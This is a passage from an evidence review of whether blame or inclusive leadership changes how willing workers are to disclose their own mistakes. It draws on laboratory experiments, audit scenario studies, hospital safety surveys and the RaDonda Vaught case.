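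The researchers favor the explanation that workers wanted to look capable. Earlier experiments showed that people care about their image even when anonymous, and here a disclosure went to the other worker as well as the manager. Failing at a task that looks easy is also more embarrassing than failing at a hard one.

This is more plausible because the sums were so small that even mild embarrassment could outweigh them. Only two of the 20 rounds counted towards a participant's pay, so the average honesty penalty was effectively worth about 2 cents, and the gain from a repair at most 20 cents.

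Still, the image explanation is untested. An experiment could test it by having workers disclose mistakes to a computer, with no other person finding out, but neither experiment did this. Neither included a condition in which managers were unable to punish, so it's unclear how much of the hiding was due to punishment. The researchers say that the mere possibility of punishment may be enough to deter disclosure. Their results are consistent with that, but also with the view that most of these workers would have kept quiet anyway.

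### Hiding over time and the managers' habits

In both experiments, the share of mistakes that workers hid rose from roughly 30% in the first round of a block to 45% in the tenth. Over the same rounds, the share of workers who made a mistake fell from 80% in the first round to about 45% by the fifth, and then stayed level. The honesty penalty was stable in the first experiment and showed no clear trend in the second after an initial drop.

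Workers may have become more confident that nobody would find out. They may also have been discouraged by the punishments they had seen, since everyone on the team learned at the end of each round what each worker had lost. Sloof and colleagues don't report whether workers were more likely to hide a mistake just after seeing a manager punish someone for disclosing one. That comparison would most directly test whether a manager's reaction changes a worker's next decision, and the experiments seem to have produced the data for it.

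Workers didn't hide mistakes often enough for silence to become self-sustaining. With low stakes in either experiment, managers in the model stop trusting silence only when workers disclose fewer than about 21% of their mistakes, and workers still disclosed about 55% in the last round.

The researchers also sorted managers by how they punished:

- 49% took more from a worker who disclosed a mistake than from workers who kept quiet before a failure.
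- 35% took most when the project failed and neither worker had disclosed anything.
- 16% never punished anyone.

If workers respond to their manager's reactions, they should hide the most mistakes under managers who mainly punish disclosure. The stable teams are the fair test of this, because workers who change manager every round can't learn any one manager's habits. In stable teams, workers hid 36% of their mistakes under managers who mainly punished disclosure, 33% under those who mainly punished silence, and 33% under those who never punished. These differences could easily be due to chance.

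This result is weak evidence against the idea that reactions shape later reporting. The comparison included only 40 managers, and only four of them never punished. Managers also chose their own style, so their teams could have differed in other ways. And each team spent only ten rounds together, some without any mistake to disclose, so workers had few chances to learn how their manager would react.

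The same comparison gives a little evidence on whether leniency makes people careless. In stable teams, at least one worker made a mistake in 74% of rounds under managers who never punished, 80% under those who mainly punished disclosure, and 71% under those who mainly punished silence. These differences weren't significant either, and with only four lenient managers they were unlikely to be. But there is no sign that punishing disclosure made workers more careful.

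A harsher manager doesn't necessarily make hiding more attractive. In the second experiment, male managers took €2.14 on average and female managers €0.87, but both added about the same extra punishment for disclosing. Managers of either sex may also have underestimated how often silent workers were hiding mistakes. When a project failed and nobody had disclosed a mistake, they estimated a 41% chance that a given worker was hiding one, but the true figure was 50%.

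### Firing, anonymity and confession

In the experiment by Baader and colleagues, workers who reported a mistake risked being fired. A mistake could reflect either a poor worker or a poor work environment, and workers couldn't tell which had caused theirs. Reporting it could help the organisation, but it might also lower the manager's opinion of the worker. According to Sloof and colleagues, managers in that experiment punished workers who reported mistakes.

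Combining anonymous reports with a greater chance of a response raised reporting by about 20 percentage points and also increased the organisation's income. Because Baader and colleagues assigned people to these conditions, their experiment is better evidence that fear and futility cause silence than a comparison between managers who chose their own style. But anonymity protects workers by stopping the manager from knowing whom to fire, so the experiment doesn't show how workers respond when a manager reacts better. Anonymity is also hard to arrange on a hospital ward, where a report about a patient's overdose usually identifies the nurse who was looking after that patient.

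Workers' hiding of mistakes in the experiments by Sloof and colleagues probably wasn't due to a belief that reporting was futile, since managers acted on almost every disclosure. Workers kept quiet about a third or more of their mistakes even though they knew that they would be heard and would gain from reporting them. However, these mistakes were definitely their own fault. Workers who can't tell whether they are to blame may find it easier to report a mistake, because that is closer to reporting a problem than to confessing.

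*A fault confessed is half redressed* (Utikal, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which one participant's failure harmed another, who learned of it either from the person responsible or through random detection. People were much more likely to confess when there was no punishment. When punishment was possible, harmed participants were less likely to punish a confessed failure than one detected at random.

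Kaplow and Shavell's argument about fines implies that leniency toward people who confess makes confession worthwhile only if hidden failures are likely enough to come out. Even if a manager sincerely believes she goes easy on people who come forward, her staff may be right to think they are safer keeping quiet.

The failures in Utikal's experiment also differed from a nurse's dosing error because they resulted from a deliberate choice that benefited the person who made it. The same is true of the lies in *Costly confessions*, a 2024 working paper by Galeotti and Rose on how possible punishment affects people's willingness to confess to lying for gain. Confessing to a lie reveals dishonesty, while admitting to a wrong dose reveals carelessness or a lack of skill. People may mind revealing one much more than the other, and managers may find one easier to forgive, so results about confessing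 to lies may not carry over to honest mistakes.

### What an hour in a laboratory can show

The percentages from these experiments don't transfer to a workplace. Participants in the two experiments by Sloof and colleagues were about 20 on average, so most were probably students, and those in the first earned about €17 for a one-hour session. The researchers say they designed the experiments to compare conditions, not to measure how common hiding is.

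People may hide mistakes more or less often in a real workplace than in the laboratory. A nurse can lose her job or her reputation among people she sees every day, which should make her more reluctant to speak up than a student who stands to lose a few cents. She also gains less personally from the repair. But she has a strong moral reason to speak up that the students lacked, because clicking on the wrong colour hurts nobody. Some mistakes on a ward are also likely to come out anyway, while hidden mistakes in the laboratory never did.

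The results about how people divide blame transfer better outside the laboratory. Untrained managers who had nothing to gain from punishing anyone still gave most of the punishment to the one person who had spoken up. They may not have meant to discourage disclosure, since they treated honest teams more leniently overall. Experienced managers might avoid this mistake, but it is easy to make when the only person known to have done something wrong is the one who admitted it.

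The laboratory managers also had few ways to react. They could cut a worker's pay or leave it alone, but they couldn't thank anyone, ask how the mistake had happened, pay a bonus for honesty or change the task so that fewer people got it wrong. The closest they could come to a learning-oriented response was to switch to the backup project and take no money. The experiments therefore compare more punishment with less, and provide little evidence about what a manager can achieve by handling a disclosure well.

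Another limitation is that a stable team in the first experiment played its ten rounds in well under an hour, while a ward team may watch the same manager for years and tell new staff about her. Sloof and colleagues conclude only that keeping a team together was not enough to improve reporting in their setting. They don't rule out that a manager's reputation, her leadership or explicit rules about reporting could make a difference in a real organisation.

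## Scenario experiments with auditors

An auditor who gets a calculation wrong has a professional reputation at stake, unlike a student who clicks on the wrong colour in a laboratory. Auditors check companies' accounts and record their tests in files called working papers, which more senior colleagues then review. Gold and colleagues note in their 2010 paper that reviewers rarely find more than half of the errors researchers plant in such files. A junior auditor who reopens a finished file, to answer a query or prepare it for storage, may therefore find a mistake of her own that every reviewer missed. Probably nobody will know if she keeps quiet, so she has a real choice about whether to disclose it.

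Owning up at that stage is especially awkward. It can hurt the auditor's appraisal, and it exposes the supervisors she has to tell to criticism, because they approved the file.

Stefaniak and Robertson (2010), in *When auditors err*, examined how the significance of a mistake and superiors' past reactions influence an auditor's likelihood of admitting it. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio looked instead at the error-management climate of a whole office, which may in practice depend on one person. In his interview with Smith School of Business, Salterio says that accounting firms set training and promotion standards centrally, but that how an office treats mistakes depends heavily on the partner who runs it. He says senior management knows which offices have "petty tyrants" in charge and rarely intervenes while those offices are profitable.

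### An error in a finished file

In the main experiment in the 2010 paper, 198 auditors from the German practice of one of the four largest accounting firms read a paper file during a training course. Nearly all were assistants, with an average of ten months' experience on audits. The researchers analysed answers from 190 of them.

The client is a manufacturer whose president has already given shareholders and lenders a profit figure and wants as few corrections as possible. The partner in charge of the audit office wants only essential corrections. While tidying the file for a final quality check, the auditor notices a mistake in the working papers. Correcting it brings the known overstatement of profit to €998,000, just below the €1 million threshold the audit team uses for a material error, one large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts.

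The mistake concerns a sample of the client's stock. Auditors who find errors in a sample have to scale them up to estimate the total error. In one version of the file, the auditor got this arithmetic wrong, which Gold and colleagues call a *mechanical* error. In the other, the auditor didn't scale up the errors at all, a *conceptual* error, which reflects worse on the auditor's understanding of the job. The researchers also varied whether the participant or a colleague of the same rank had made the mistake.

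Finally, they varied the description of the office. Half the participants read that their managing partner believed in "getting it right the first time", that they had seen senior staff come out of review meetings "nearly reduced to tears", and that reporting this error would make their next appraisal much more negative. The other half read that the partner saw errors as a natural part of learning, that experienced reviewers coached staff who had missed something, and that reporting the error would not affect an appraisal unless the auditor kept repeating it. The researchers call this a difference in climate, but the descriptions also included explicit predictions of how reporting would affect the auditor's appraisal.

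Each participant saw one version and rated how likely they were to report the problem to someone responsible for the audit, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

### Where climate mattered

| Whose error, and what kind | Blaming office | Open office | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, mechanical | 8.85 | 9.39 | +0.54 |
| Own, conceptual | 8.85 | 7.90 | −0.95 |
| Colleague's, mechanical | 7.51 | 8.81 | +1.30 |
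| Colleague's, conceptual | 8.19 | 8.96 | +0.77 |

Over all four rows, auditors were about half a point more willing to report errors in the open office, but this difference came entirely from colleagues' errors. After adjusting for participants' experience of reviewing, Gold and colleagues found that an open climate raised willingness to report a colleague's error from 7.86 to 8.91. For the auditor's own errors, the averages were 8.80 in the blaming office and 8.65 in the open one, which do not differ significantly. Reporting a colleague isn't disclosure in the sense used here, so the experiment found no effect of climate on disclosure, the behaviour that matters most.

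This wasn't because participants had missed the description. When asked whether making errors would hurt auditors who later wanted to transfer to another office, they gave an average answer of +3 in the blaming office and −3 in the open one, on a scale from −5 to +5.

The null result for auditors' own errors is fairly precise. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that an open climate could have lowered willingness to disclose them by as much as 0.8 points or raised it by as much as 0.5. But a third of all participants chose 10, the top of the scale. Gold and colleagues point out that this crowding makes effects harder to find, so it can't explain the effects they did find. It could help explain why they found no effect on willingness to disclose one's own errors, which already averaged close to 9 in the blaming office.

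The researchers also excluded four participants whose answers were more than four standard deviations from the average. Since the average was about 8.6 and the maximum was 10, those answers must have been low. The exclusions therefore removed people who were unlikely to report an error, which matters in a study of who stays silent. If all four had been considering their own error in the blaming office and had answered 0, including them would have lowered that group's average to about 8.2, below the open office's average. There is no particular reason to think that they were, but four people could have reversed the result for own errors.

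Another possibility is that the blaming office didn't have a much higher honesty penalty. Its partner punished people for errors whether they admitted them or the errors were discovered another way, and the file was about to go to another partner for a quality check. An auditor who feared that this second partner would find the error had a reason to report it first. But participants read that the error was hard to detect, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

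### Careless slips and gaps in understanding

Gold and colleagues predicted that climate would matter more for mechanical errors than for conceptual ones. Anyone can slip up in arithmetic when short of time, so an auditor in an open office has little to fear from admitting it. A conceptual error might make her look incompetent, and a tolerant boss can't do much about that. On average, the results fit this prediction. Willingness to report mechanical errors was 0.95 points higher in the open office, while willingness to report conceptual errors did not differ. But the average for conceptual errors combines two opposite results. As the table shows, auditors in the open office were more willing to report a colleague's conceptual error but less willing to report their own.

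Chance is the most likely explanation for the drop for auditors' own conceptual errors, since each group had only 25 auditors and there was no significant three-way interaction between climate, error type and whose error it was. Worry about looking incompetent could cancel the benefit of an open climate, but it doesn't explain why auditors would be more willing to report their errors in an office where doing so could hurt their appraisal.

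The published article, *Error Management in Audit Firms* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2014), likewise reports that an open climate made auditors more likely to report their own mechanical errors, but not their own conceptual ones, and more likely to report peers' errors of both types. Further analysis suggested that concern about the impression they make was one obstacle to reporting conceptual errors. Sloof and colleagues favour a similar explanation for why their laboratory workers hid mistakes even at a loss to themselves. In the interview, Salterio says more broadly that auditors in open climates were generally more willing to report errors, whether their own or a peer's. The detailed results from 2010 don't support that for auditors' own errors.

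Two other results showed the opposite pattern, with climate mattering more for conceptual errors than for mechanical ones. Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a large pilot with 176 auditors from five other firms, which did not vary whose error it was. Average willingness to report was 7.01 in the open office and 5.62 in the blaming one. Only 7% of participants chose 10, which left more room for climate to have a visible effect. The difference between the two climates was 2.14 points for conceptual errors and only 0.82 for mechanical ones. In the 2013 paper by Gold and colleagues, which covered auditors' own errors that superiors were extremely unlikely to detect, climate also mattered more for conceptual errors than for calculation errors.

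The pilot isn't a clean comparison, because every version of its file contained an additional conceptual error, the auditors' failure to allow for sampling uncertainty. Still, it would be unwise to tell a manager that a kind reaction works for slips but not for misunderstandings, or the reverse, because the evidence that climate matters is stronger than the evidence about which errors it matters for.

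### Protecting other people from blame

Auditors in the blaming office were 0.94 points less willing to report a colleague's error than their own, while those in the open office showed no significant gap. Gold and colleagues explain this by the norm against telling tales, which is presumably stronger when the person you report will suffer for it.

Perreault, Wainberg and Luippold (2017), in *The Impact of Client Error-Management Climate*, found something similar among external auditors, who don't work for the organisation that does the punishing. The auditors thought that an error made by a client's employee and discovered by an auditor was less likely to be reported if the client punished employees for errors. They also thought reporting less likely if the auditor got on well with the employee, and this effect was stronger when the client was punitive.

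An external auditor has no obvious reason to fear the client's discipline, so this looks more like sympathy than self-protection. A punitive response can therefore discourage people from reporting others' mistakes as well as admitting their own. On a hospital ward, a pharmacist with nothing to hide might correct a wrong dose and never mention it because they like the nurse, particularly if the last nurse to make that mistake faced a disciplinary hearing. As with the colleagues' errors, though, this is evidence about reporting others, and it doesn't show that blame stops people from disclosing their own mistakes.

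Pressure to blame individuals can also come from outside the firm. Salterio says that North American inspectors, frustrated that audit quality wasn't improving, began around 2009 to press firms to hold individuals accountable for mistakes and punish them. He worries that this leads people to hide their errors. If he is right, a partner who wants to react constructively may not be free to do so, and staff who know that will discount the partner's assurances, though none of these experiments tested this.

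### What people say they would do

The auditors in these studies circled a number but didn't disclose anything, and circling a high number had no consequences for them. Sloof and colleagues therefore describe the 2013 and 2014 studies as unincentivised. The contrast between their own scenario study and their paid experiments is a reason to be cautious about imagined choices.

The high scores are also hard to reconcile with experience. Salterio says that he and his co-authors began this research partly because they had all met colleagues who found errors in audit files and didn't report them. Their 2010 paper cites research suggesting that senior staff on audits are rarely troubled by the ethics of staying silent. Yet the auditors in the experiment rated their own willingness to disclose at almost 9 out of 10. Some were probably describing how an auditor ought to behave.

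Exaggeration of this kind matters less for comparisons. If everyone overstates their honesty by a point, the difference between the two offices stays the same. But the scale stops at 10, so people who are already fairly honest have less room to exaggerate, and the difference shrinks. In an extreme case, the researchers told participants in the main experiment about a further €300,000 of possible misstatement and asked again. Almost everyone gave a very high answer, so there was no variation left for climate to explain.

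Details of the case can also matter as much as the climate. Average willingness was 2.2 points lower in the pilot than in the main experiment, even though the pilot's total misstatement was slightly larger and just above the material amount. Gold and colleagues had expected this because the pilot file started with a smaller known misstatement, and auditors tend to anchor on what they already know. The participants also came from different firms, which may also explain the difference. Either way, a figure such as 8.57 out of 10 doesn't show what share of errors auditors would disclose.

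The 2013 study asked about other people, which might get franker answers. But in the main 2010 experiment, Gold and colleagues asked auditors about both themselves and their peers, and found no significant difference between the answers. The participants may not have been flattering themselves, or they may have flattered their peers just as much.

Auditors' answers about what others would do also show only what they believe blame does. Most people have probably heard that blame makes people hide mistakes, so auditors could repeat this without having seen it happen in their own office. These beliefs still matter because an auditor who thinks everyone else keeps quiet may feel foolish reporting a mistake.

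### What random assignment adds

Scenario experiments can isolate the effect of a partner's reaction to mistakes, which is hard to do in field studies. In real life, a blaming office may also have different clients, busier staff or more errors, and its partner may have become harsh because the staff kept making mistakes. A staff survey that finds more openness under kinder managers therefore can't establish that the kindness is the reason. Sloof and colleagues add that real mistakes often go unnoticed for some time, and that in a team it can be hard to tell who made them. In the experiment, every participant with a given type of error saw the same figures, and the kind of partner they read about was chosen at random. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the description of the office is the reason.

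However, the description of the open office combined a tolerant partner, coaching, a protected appraisal and a chance to learn from the error. Participants who preferred it may have cared only about the appraisal. A manager therefore cannot learn from this experiment whether to change her tone or the appraisal form.

Participants also read what kind of partner they had, whereas real employees have to infer this. Such scenarios can therefore show how people respond to a leader whose reactions they already know, but not how quickly one bad meeting changes their expectations or whether a good meeting reverses the change.

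### Evidence from other workplaces

In a more recent experiment outside auditing, *What Determines Civil Servants’ Error Response*, Fischer and Weißmüller (2024) asked 276 German civil servants how they would handle their own errors at work. They used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge invented cases that differ in several features, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Across 1,104 judgements, the type of error and the harm it did determined whether civil servants would report and correct it. Their responses were independent of the organisation's error culture and their personal attitude to errors.

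This result, from a preregistered study in a different profession, agrees with the null result for auditors' own errors. It is less direct evidence about leaders because it concerns an organisation's culture rather than one manager's reactions, and a civil servant in a generally punitive agency may still have a boss she can talk to.

A German research project that combined field studies with experiments reached a more favourable conclusion about culture. According to the German Research Foundation (DFG) summary, *The Microfoundations of Error Reporting*, an error-friendly culture increased error reporting, and an obvious opportunity to learn from the error seemed to be crucial. A blame culture increased negative emotions, which reduced reporting, but people who saw something to learn were more inclined to report despite those emotions.

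This fits the argument by Baader and colleagues that both futility and fear deter reporting. The auditors' open office offered both leniency and a chance to learn, but the researchers did not test them separately. They could do so by adding an office where the partner forgives errors but does nothing about them.

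## Surveys of inclusive leaders and their teams

The auditors in the scenario experiments read a description of their managing partner. Surveys can measure how hospital staff see leaders they have worked with, but nobody assigns those leaders to teams at random. Most researchers have also measured how safe people feel or how keen they are to improve care, and only a few have looked at whether people report mistakes.

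### Doctors who ask for input

Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff at 23 neonatal intensive care units, which treat premature and very sick babies, in the United States and Canada. All the units had joined a programme to improve care that required doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists to pool what they knew. The researchers received 1,440 completed surveys in 2003 and 2004, from 46% of the people they contacted.

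Nurses and therapists rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the doctors in charge encouraged nurses to take the initiative, asked other professions for input, and "do not value the opinion of others equally". Agreement with the last statement counted against the doctors. Nembhard and Edmondson didn't use doctors' ratings of their own inclusiveness, because leaders may consider themselves inclusive when nobody else does. Doctors, nurses and therapists all rated psychological safety, using statements such as "Members of this NICU are able to bring up problems and tough issues".

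Doctors felt safest, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists. The gap between doctors and the other two professions was smaller in units where staff rated the doctors in charge as more inclusive, because nurses and therapists there felt nearly as safe as the doctors did. Differences in inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the variation between units in average psychological safety.

Nembhard and Edmondson then looked at engagement in quality improvement, asking staff, for example, whether they wanted to be very involved in improvement work in the coming year. Units that scored one point higher on inclusiveness scored 0.41 points higher on engagement. When the researchers controlled for psychological safety, the figure for inclusiveness fell to 0.11 and was no longer significant. Psychological safety statistically accounted for about three-quarters of the association between inclusiveness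 and engagement, though this estimate is rough because it comes from 23 units.

The study measured engagement but included no error reports, so it did not measure disclosure. A nurse could volunteer for every improvement project on the unit and still keep quiet about a wrong dose, because volunteering probably makes her look good while admitting the error may make her look careless.

The response rate is another concern. Nembhard and Edmondson worried most that people who felt unsafe had not answered, which would make bad units look better than they were. The answers went straight to the researchers, but the leader of each unit's improvement team passed on the invitation, which may not have reassured nervous staff.

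### Learning from failures in one hospital

Hirak, Peng and colleagues (2012) studied mistakes more directly in *Linking Leader Inclusiveness to Work Unit Performance*. They followed 224 members of 55 units in an Israeli hospital through three rounds of measurement. The first covered the leader's inclusiveness and members' psychological safety. The second covered learning from failures, meaning that members openly discussed why something had gone wrong and changed the working habits behind it. In the third, senior managers rated each unit's performance.

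Units whose members felt safer in the first round learned more from failures in the second and got better ratings in the third. The standardised effect of safety on later performance was 0.47, but it fell to 0.05 once the researchers accounted for learning from failures. This fits the idea that feeling able to share bad news doesn't improve a unit's performance unless people also act on the news, for example by relabelling vials.

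Inclusive leadership was more strongly associated with psychological safety in units that were already performing poorly. Members of high-performing units tended to feel safe whatever their leader was like. Hirak and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which poor performance has repercussions that make people afraid to speak, so the unit fails to learn what it is doing wrong. They think an inclusive leader can break this cycle. A simpler explanation is that a leader whose unit rarely fails has few occasions to react badly, so her staff have little to fear even if she isn't inclusive.

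The researchers measured both the leader and psychological safety in the first round, so having three rounds helps least with the link between them, which matters most here. The sample was also thin, with about four members per unit. A unit can also learn from failures that everyone already knows about, so these results don't show that anyone disclosed a mistake they could have hidden.

### Daily surveys in intensive care

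The doctor in charge of an intensive care unit can change from one day to the next, so answers to a general question about "the leader" may describe several people. Diabes, Ervin and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological Safety in Intensive Care Unit Rounding Teams*, avoided this by surveying 12 units in Pennsylvania on ten consecutive weekdays. They emailed the questions at 3 p.m. and closed the survey at 7 a.m. the next day, so that people would answer about that day's leader and team. They received 553 responses from 270 people, a 39% response rate.

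Staff who rated the day's leader one point higher for inclusiveness, on a five-point scale, felt 0.32 points safer. How often they had worked with that doctor before made no difference. Staff may still learn from experience, because getting to know a doctor should make them feel safer if the doctor is kind and less safe if the doctor is harsh, and these effects could cancel out.

Diabes and colleagues also checked hospital records to see whether patients on ventilators had received two recommended forms of care: settings that protect the lungs, and a trial of breathing without the machine's full support. Teams that felt safer thought they worked together better, but they were no more likely to provide either form of care. A one-point increase in a team's psychological safety was associated with 23% less use of the protective settings (95% confidence interval 43% less to 4% more), so a large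 benefit looks unlikely for that outcome.

This result supports only limited conclusions. Half the teams had safety scores between 4.03 and 4.50, so a one-point difference is much larger than the typical gap between teams. Most teams gave the breathing trial to every eligible patient and had no room to improve. Both practices are fairly routine, and staff may carry them out whether or not they feel able to challenge a doctor. The result is weak evidence about disclosure, but it is a reason not to assume that a team that feels safer does everything better.

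### Coaching, intentions and blame

*The impact of patient safety culture and the leader coaching behaviour* (Chegini, Kakemam and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 256 emergency nurses in 18 hospitals in Tabriz, Iran. The nurses rated how well their managers gave direction, developed staff, evaluated performance and built relationships. They also said how often they would report a harmless error of their own, how often they would report a colleague's, and how often they shared information about errors with others. Only the question about reporting their own errors concerns disclosure, but the researchers combined all three into one score for intention to report.

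Nurses who rated their manager's coaching one point higher scored only about 0.2 points higher, on a five-point scale, on intention to report errors. Coaching, patient safety culture, age, experience and the other factors in the analysis together explained only 4.7% of the variation in intention. A nurse's opinion of her manager would therefore barely help predict whether she says she would report an error, let alone whether she actually would.

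The same nurses completed AHRQ's standard questionnaire on patient safety culture, which includes a score for "non-punitive response to error". Disagreeing that staff feel their mistakes are held against them, for example, counts as a positive answer. Only 19.7% of answers for this score were positive, the lowest of the 12 scores, yet 65.8% were positive about what managers expected and did to promote safety. Many nurses apparently believed both that their manager took safety seriously and that a mistake would count against them.

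American hospitals show a similar but smaller gap. In the 2024 survey that AONL summarises, 80% of respondents said that their supervisors consider staff suggestions for improving safety, discourage shortcuts and address safety concerns, but only 64% gave positive answers about how leaders respond to mistakes. Some leaders may welcome ideas more readily than admissions, in which case a nurse can't predict from a leader's high score for inclusiveness what will happen if she admits giving a wrong dose. The exact percentages deserve less weight, because hospitals choose whether to submit their results and, according to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*, those that do are not representative of all US hospitals.

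A poor score for non-punitive response also doesn't show who punishes staff, which could be the head nurse, the hospital's disciplinary office or unkind colleagues. A ward manager who reacts well to mistakes may therefore still get a poor score because others in the hospital react badly.

### Errors reported to head nurses

Of the studies in this section, Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (*Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, 2012) come closest to linking a leader's conduct to real reports. They surveyed 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals about whether the head nurse's actions matched what she said about safety. They measured psychological safety partly by asking whether team members held mistakes against one another, according to McKnight's (*Study finds medical error reduction trigger*). Infection Control Today says that six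 months after the survey, the researchers examined how the answers related to the number of treatment errors nurses reported to the head nurse.

Teams whose head nurse acted in line with what she said gave safety a higher priority and felt safer speaking up. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer errors, presumably because they made fewer, while teams that felt safer speaking up reported more. A head nurse could therefore improve both without changing the number of reports.

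The link between safety priority and the number of reports was also stronger in teams that felt psychologically safer. We would expect this if psychological safety makes people more willing to report, because the same drop in errors would then produce a larger drop in reports. Suppose nurses notice all their errors, and a team that starts taking safety more seriously cuts them from 100 to 60. If its nurses disclose 20% of errors, reports fall by 8, from 20 to 12. If they disclose 50%, reports fall by 20, from 50 to 30.

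This is encouraging evidence for the theory, but Leroy and colleagues had no independent count of errors, so they couldn't rule out that teams that felt safer made more errors. Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) also say in *Psychological safety and patient safety* that the outcome covered only errors that harmed a patient. Such errors are harder to hide than a wrong dose that does no harm, so reporting one isn't always disclosure in the strict sense.

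The Belgian study's result is easy to misread as its opposite. McKnight's described it as a reduction in treatment errors, which a count of reports can't establish. A systematic review by Montgomery and colleagues describes the relationship between psychological safety and reported errors in the study as negative, although the study's abstract gives it as positive.

Montgomery and colleagues reviewed nine studies, published up to February 2024, that compared psychological safety with observable outcomes or reporting behaviour. Five found a significant relationship, but the outcomes, which included error reports, infections and the restraint of psychiatric patients, were too varied to combine in a meta-analysis. In one study, psychiatric units with higher psychological safety used less physical restraint but put more patients in seclusion. The reviewers drew no clear conclusion about whether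 psychological safety makes patients safer.

*Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems* (Jung and colleagues, 2023), which covers several professions in radiation oncology, complicates the link between safety and reporting. According to Montgomery and colleagues, doctors felt safest, as they did in the neonatal units, but professions that felt less safe were more likely to use the incident reporting system. This may reflect professional habits, since nurses generally file more incident reports than doctors. It may also be because someone who fears a conversation with a senior colleague can fill in a form on a computer instead. Feeling unsafe may therefore change where people report a problem, as well as whether they do.

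### Whether leaders cause the difference

Bayer, Turan and Altunkeser (2026) surveyed 295 nurses in two Ankara hospitals for *Transformational Leadership and the Reporting of Patient Safety Events Among Emergency Nurses*. The nurses rated how far their manager was a "transformational" leader, one who inspires staff with a vision, sets an example and pays attention to individuals. They also rated their own psychological safety and how often harmless mistakes and near misses are reported. Leadership had a correlation of 0.51 with psychological safety and 0.38 with reporting, and psychological safety had a correlation of 0.51 with reporting. It is hard to infer causes from these correlations.

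Each nurse answered all the questions on one form, so how happy or exhausted she was at work may have affected her ratings of her manager, her team and its reporting habits. If general contentment accounted for half the variation in each score, any two scores would have a correlation of 0.5 even if neither influenced the other. Bayer and colleagues tested for this problem and found that one factor accounted for 40% of the variation in all the answers. They were reassured because this is below the customary limit of 50%, but a nurse's mood could still have inflated the correlations considerably.

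Nembhard and Edmondson reduced this problem by averaging the leader ratings across each unit, so that one unhappy nurse had little influence, but averaging can't remove a mood that the whole unit shares. Hirak and colleagues went further by having senior managers rate performance, but this reduces the problem only for the later links in their causal chain. Diabes and colleagues took their outcomes from hospital records and found that psychological safety was clearly related to teamwork, which the same staff had rated, but not to the recorded care. Howell and colleagues also compared staff opinions with recorded reports, and found a correlation of only −0.18 between perceived punishment and reporting rates. The outcomes and settings differ, but these results suggest that correlations as high as 0.5 are partly due to the same people answering both sets of questions.

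*Speaking up about patient safety concerns* cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, which found that employees' perceptions of their supervisor's behaviour play a crucial role in psychological safety. Combining many surveys gives a more precise correlation, but if the same employees rated both their supervisor and their own psychological safety in most of them, the combined correlation has the same bias as the individual surveys.

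The direction of cause is also uncertain. Bayer and colleagues interpret their results as a chain from leadership to psychological safety to reporting, with an indirect effect of 0.215 and a direct effect of 0.167. But their published correlations equally fit the reverse chain, in which nurses who see mistakes being reported without trouble come to feel safer and therefore think better of their manager. The same calculation for the reverse chain gives an indirect effect of 0.214 and a direct effect of 0.169.

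Good units may also make leaders more approachable, since a doctor on a short-staffed unit may snap at the nurses. Diabes and colleagues provide the best check on this, because they asked about the strain of each day's work. Adjusting for strain, familiarity and role clarity reduced the association between inclusiveness and safety only from 0.34 to 0.32, so a stressful day doesn't seem to explain why staff felt less safe with some leaders. The daily surveys could have shown how the same nurse felt under different doctors, but half the participants answered only once.

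Measuring leadership before safety gives slightly stronger evidence, because a passing mood is less likely to explain both answers. *Inclusive Leadership, Psychological Safety, AI Readiness, and Nurses' AI Literacy* (2026) found that nurses who saw their leaders as inclusive in the first of three surveys felt more psychologically safe in the second. The final outcome was what nurses knew about AI, so only the link between leadership and safety is relevant here. Lasting differences between units could still explain that link, since a well-run unit in the first survey was probably still well run in the second. Random assignment would address this. For instance, researchers could train a randomly chosen group of leaders in how to react to mistakes and compare their teams with those of leaders still waiting for the training.

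Perceptions can also be a poor measure of behaviour. Bayer and colleagues asked nurses how many events they had personally reported in the past year, which is closer to behaviour, but they only described the answers and left them out of the analysis of leadership. Oliveira, Costeira and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Safety Culture in the Context of Critical Care*, asked 57 Portuguese nurses the same question, and 33 said they had reported none. Those nurses may have been careful, unaware of their errors or silent about them.

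The number of reports a person files depends on more than the workplace climate. *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities* (2026) found that more experienced staff in surgical departments were more likely to have reported an incident in the past year, after adjusting for safety culture scores. They may recognise incidents more easily, know the reporting procedure better or have encountered more problems.

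Leroy and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour, rather than perceptions, by counting reports, but they couldn't see the errors that nobody reported. In Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital units, investigators also searched patients' charts for errors. Her result is still the most direct sign in these surveys that staff report more under some managers, but it rests on the smallest number of teams. Like the other surveys, hers measured managers' general conduct rather than their response to a particular admission, so none of them can show what a nurse did about his next mistake after seeing a colleague blamed for hers.

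## Reporting before and after visible blame or promised protection

Researchers can compare a group's reports before and after a well-publicised punishment. Errors rarely become much less common overnight, so a sudden drop in reports would suggest that people had become more reluctant to report.

### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to an electronic drug cabinet for the sedative Versed. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught’s conviction?*, she typed "VE", not realising that the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When nothing came out, she overrode the cabinet to reach a larger selection and typed "VE" again. This time she took out vecuronium, a powerful paralytic, and the patient died.

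Vaught reported the error promptly, as her hospital required, and the hospital fired her eight days later, according to Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation. Her report may not have been a disclosure in the strict sense, because a death is hard to hide. But nurses who followed the case saw someone lose her job and licence and get a criminal record after admitting a mistake at once.

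Four days after the verdict, AACN (2022), an association of critical-care nurses, predicted that the verdict would harm timely and honest reporting. The American Nurses Association gave a similar warning at the time. A critical-care specialist in San Diego later told Fortune (2022) that he had already noticed a sizeable percentage of nurses changing how they practised, but his observation doesn't show whether they reported less often.

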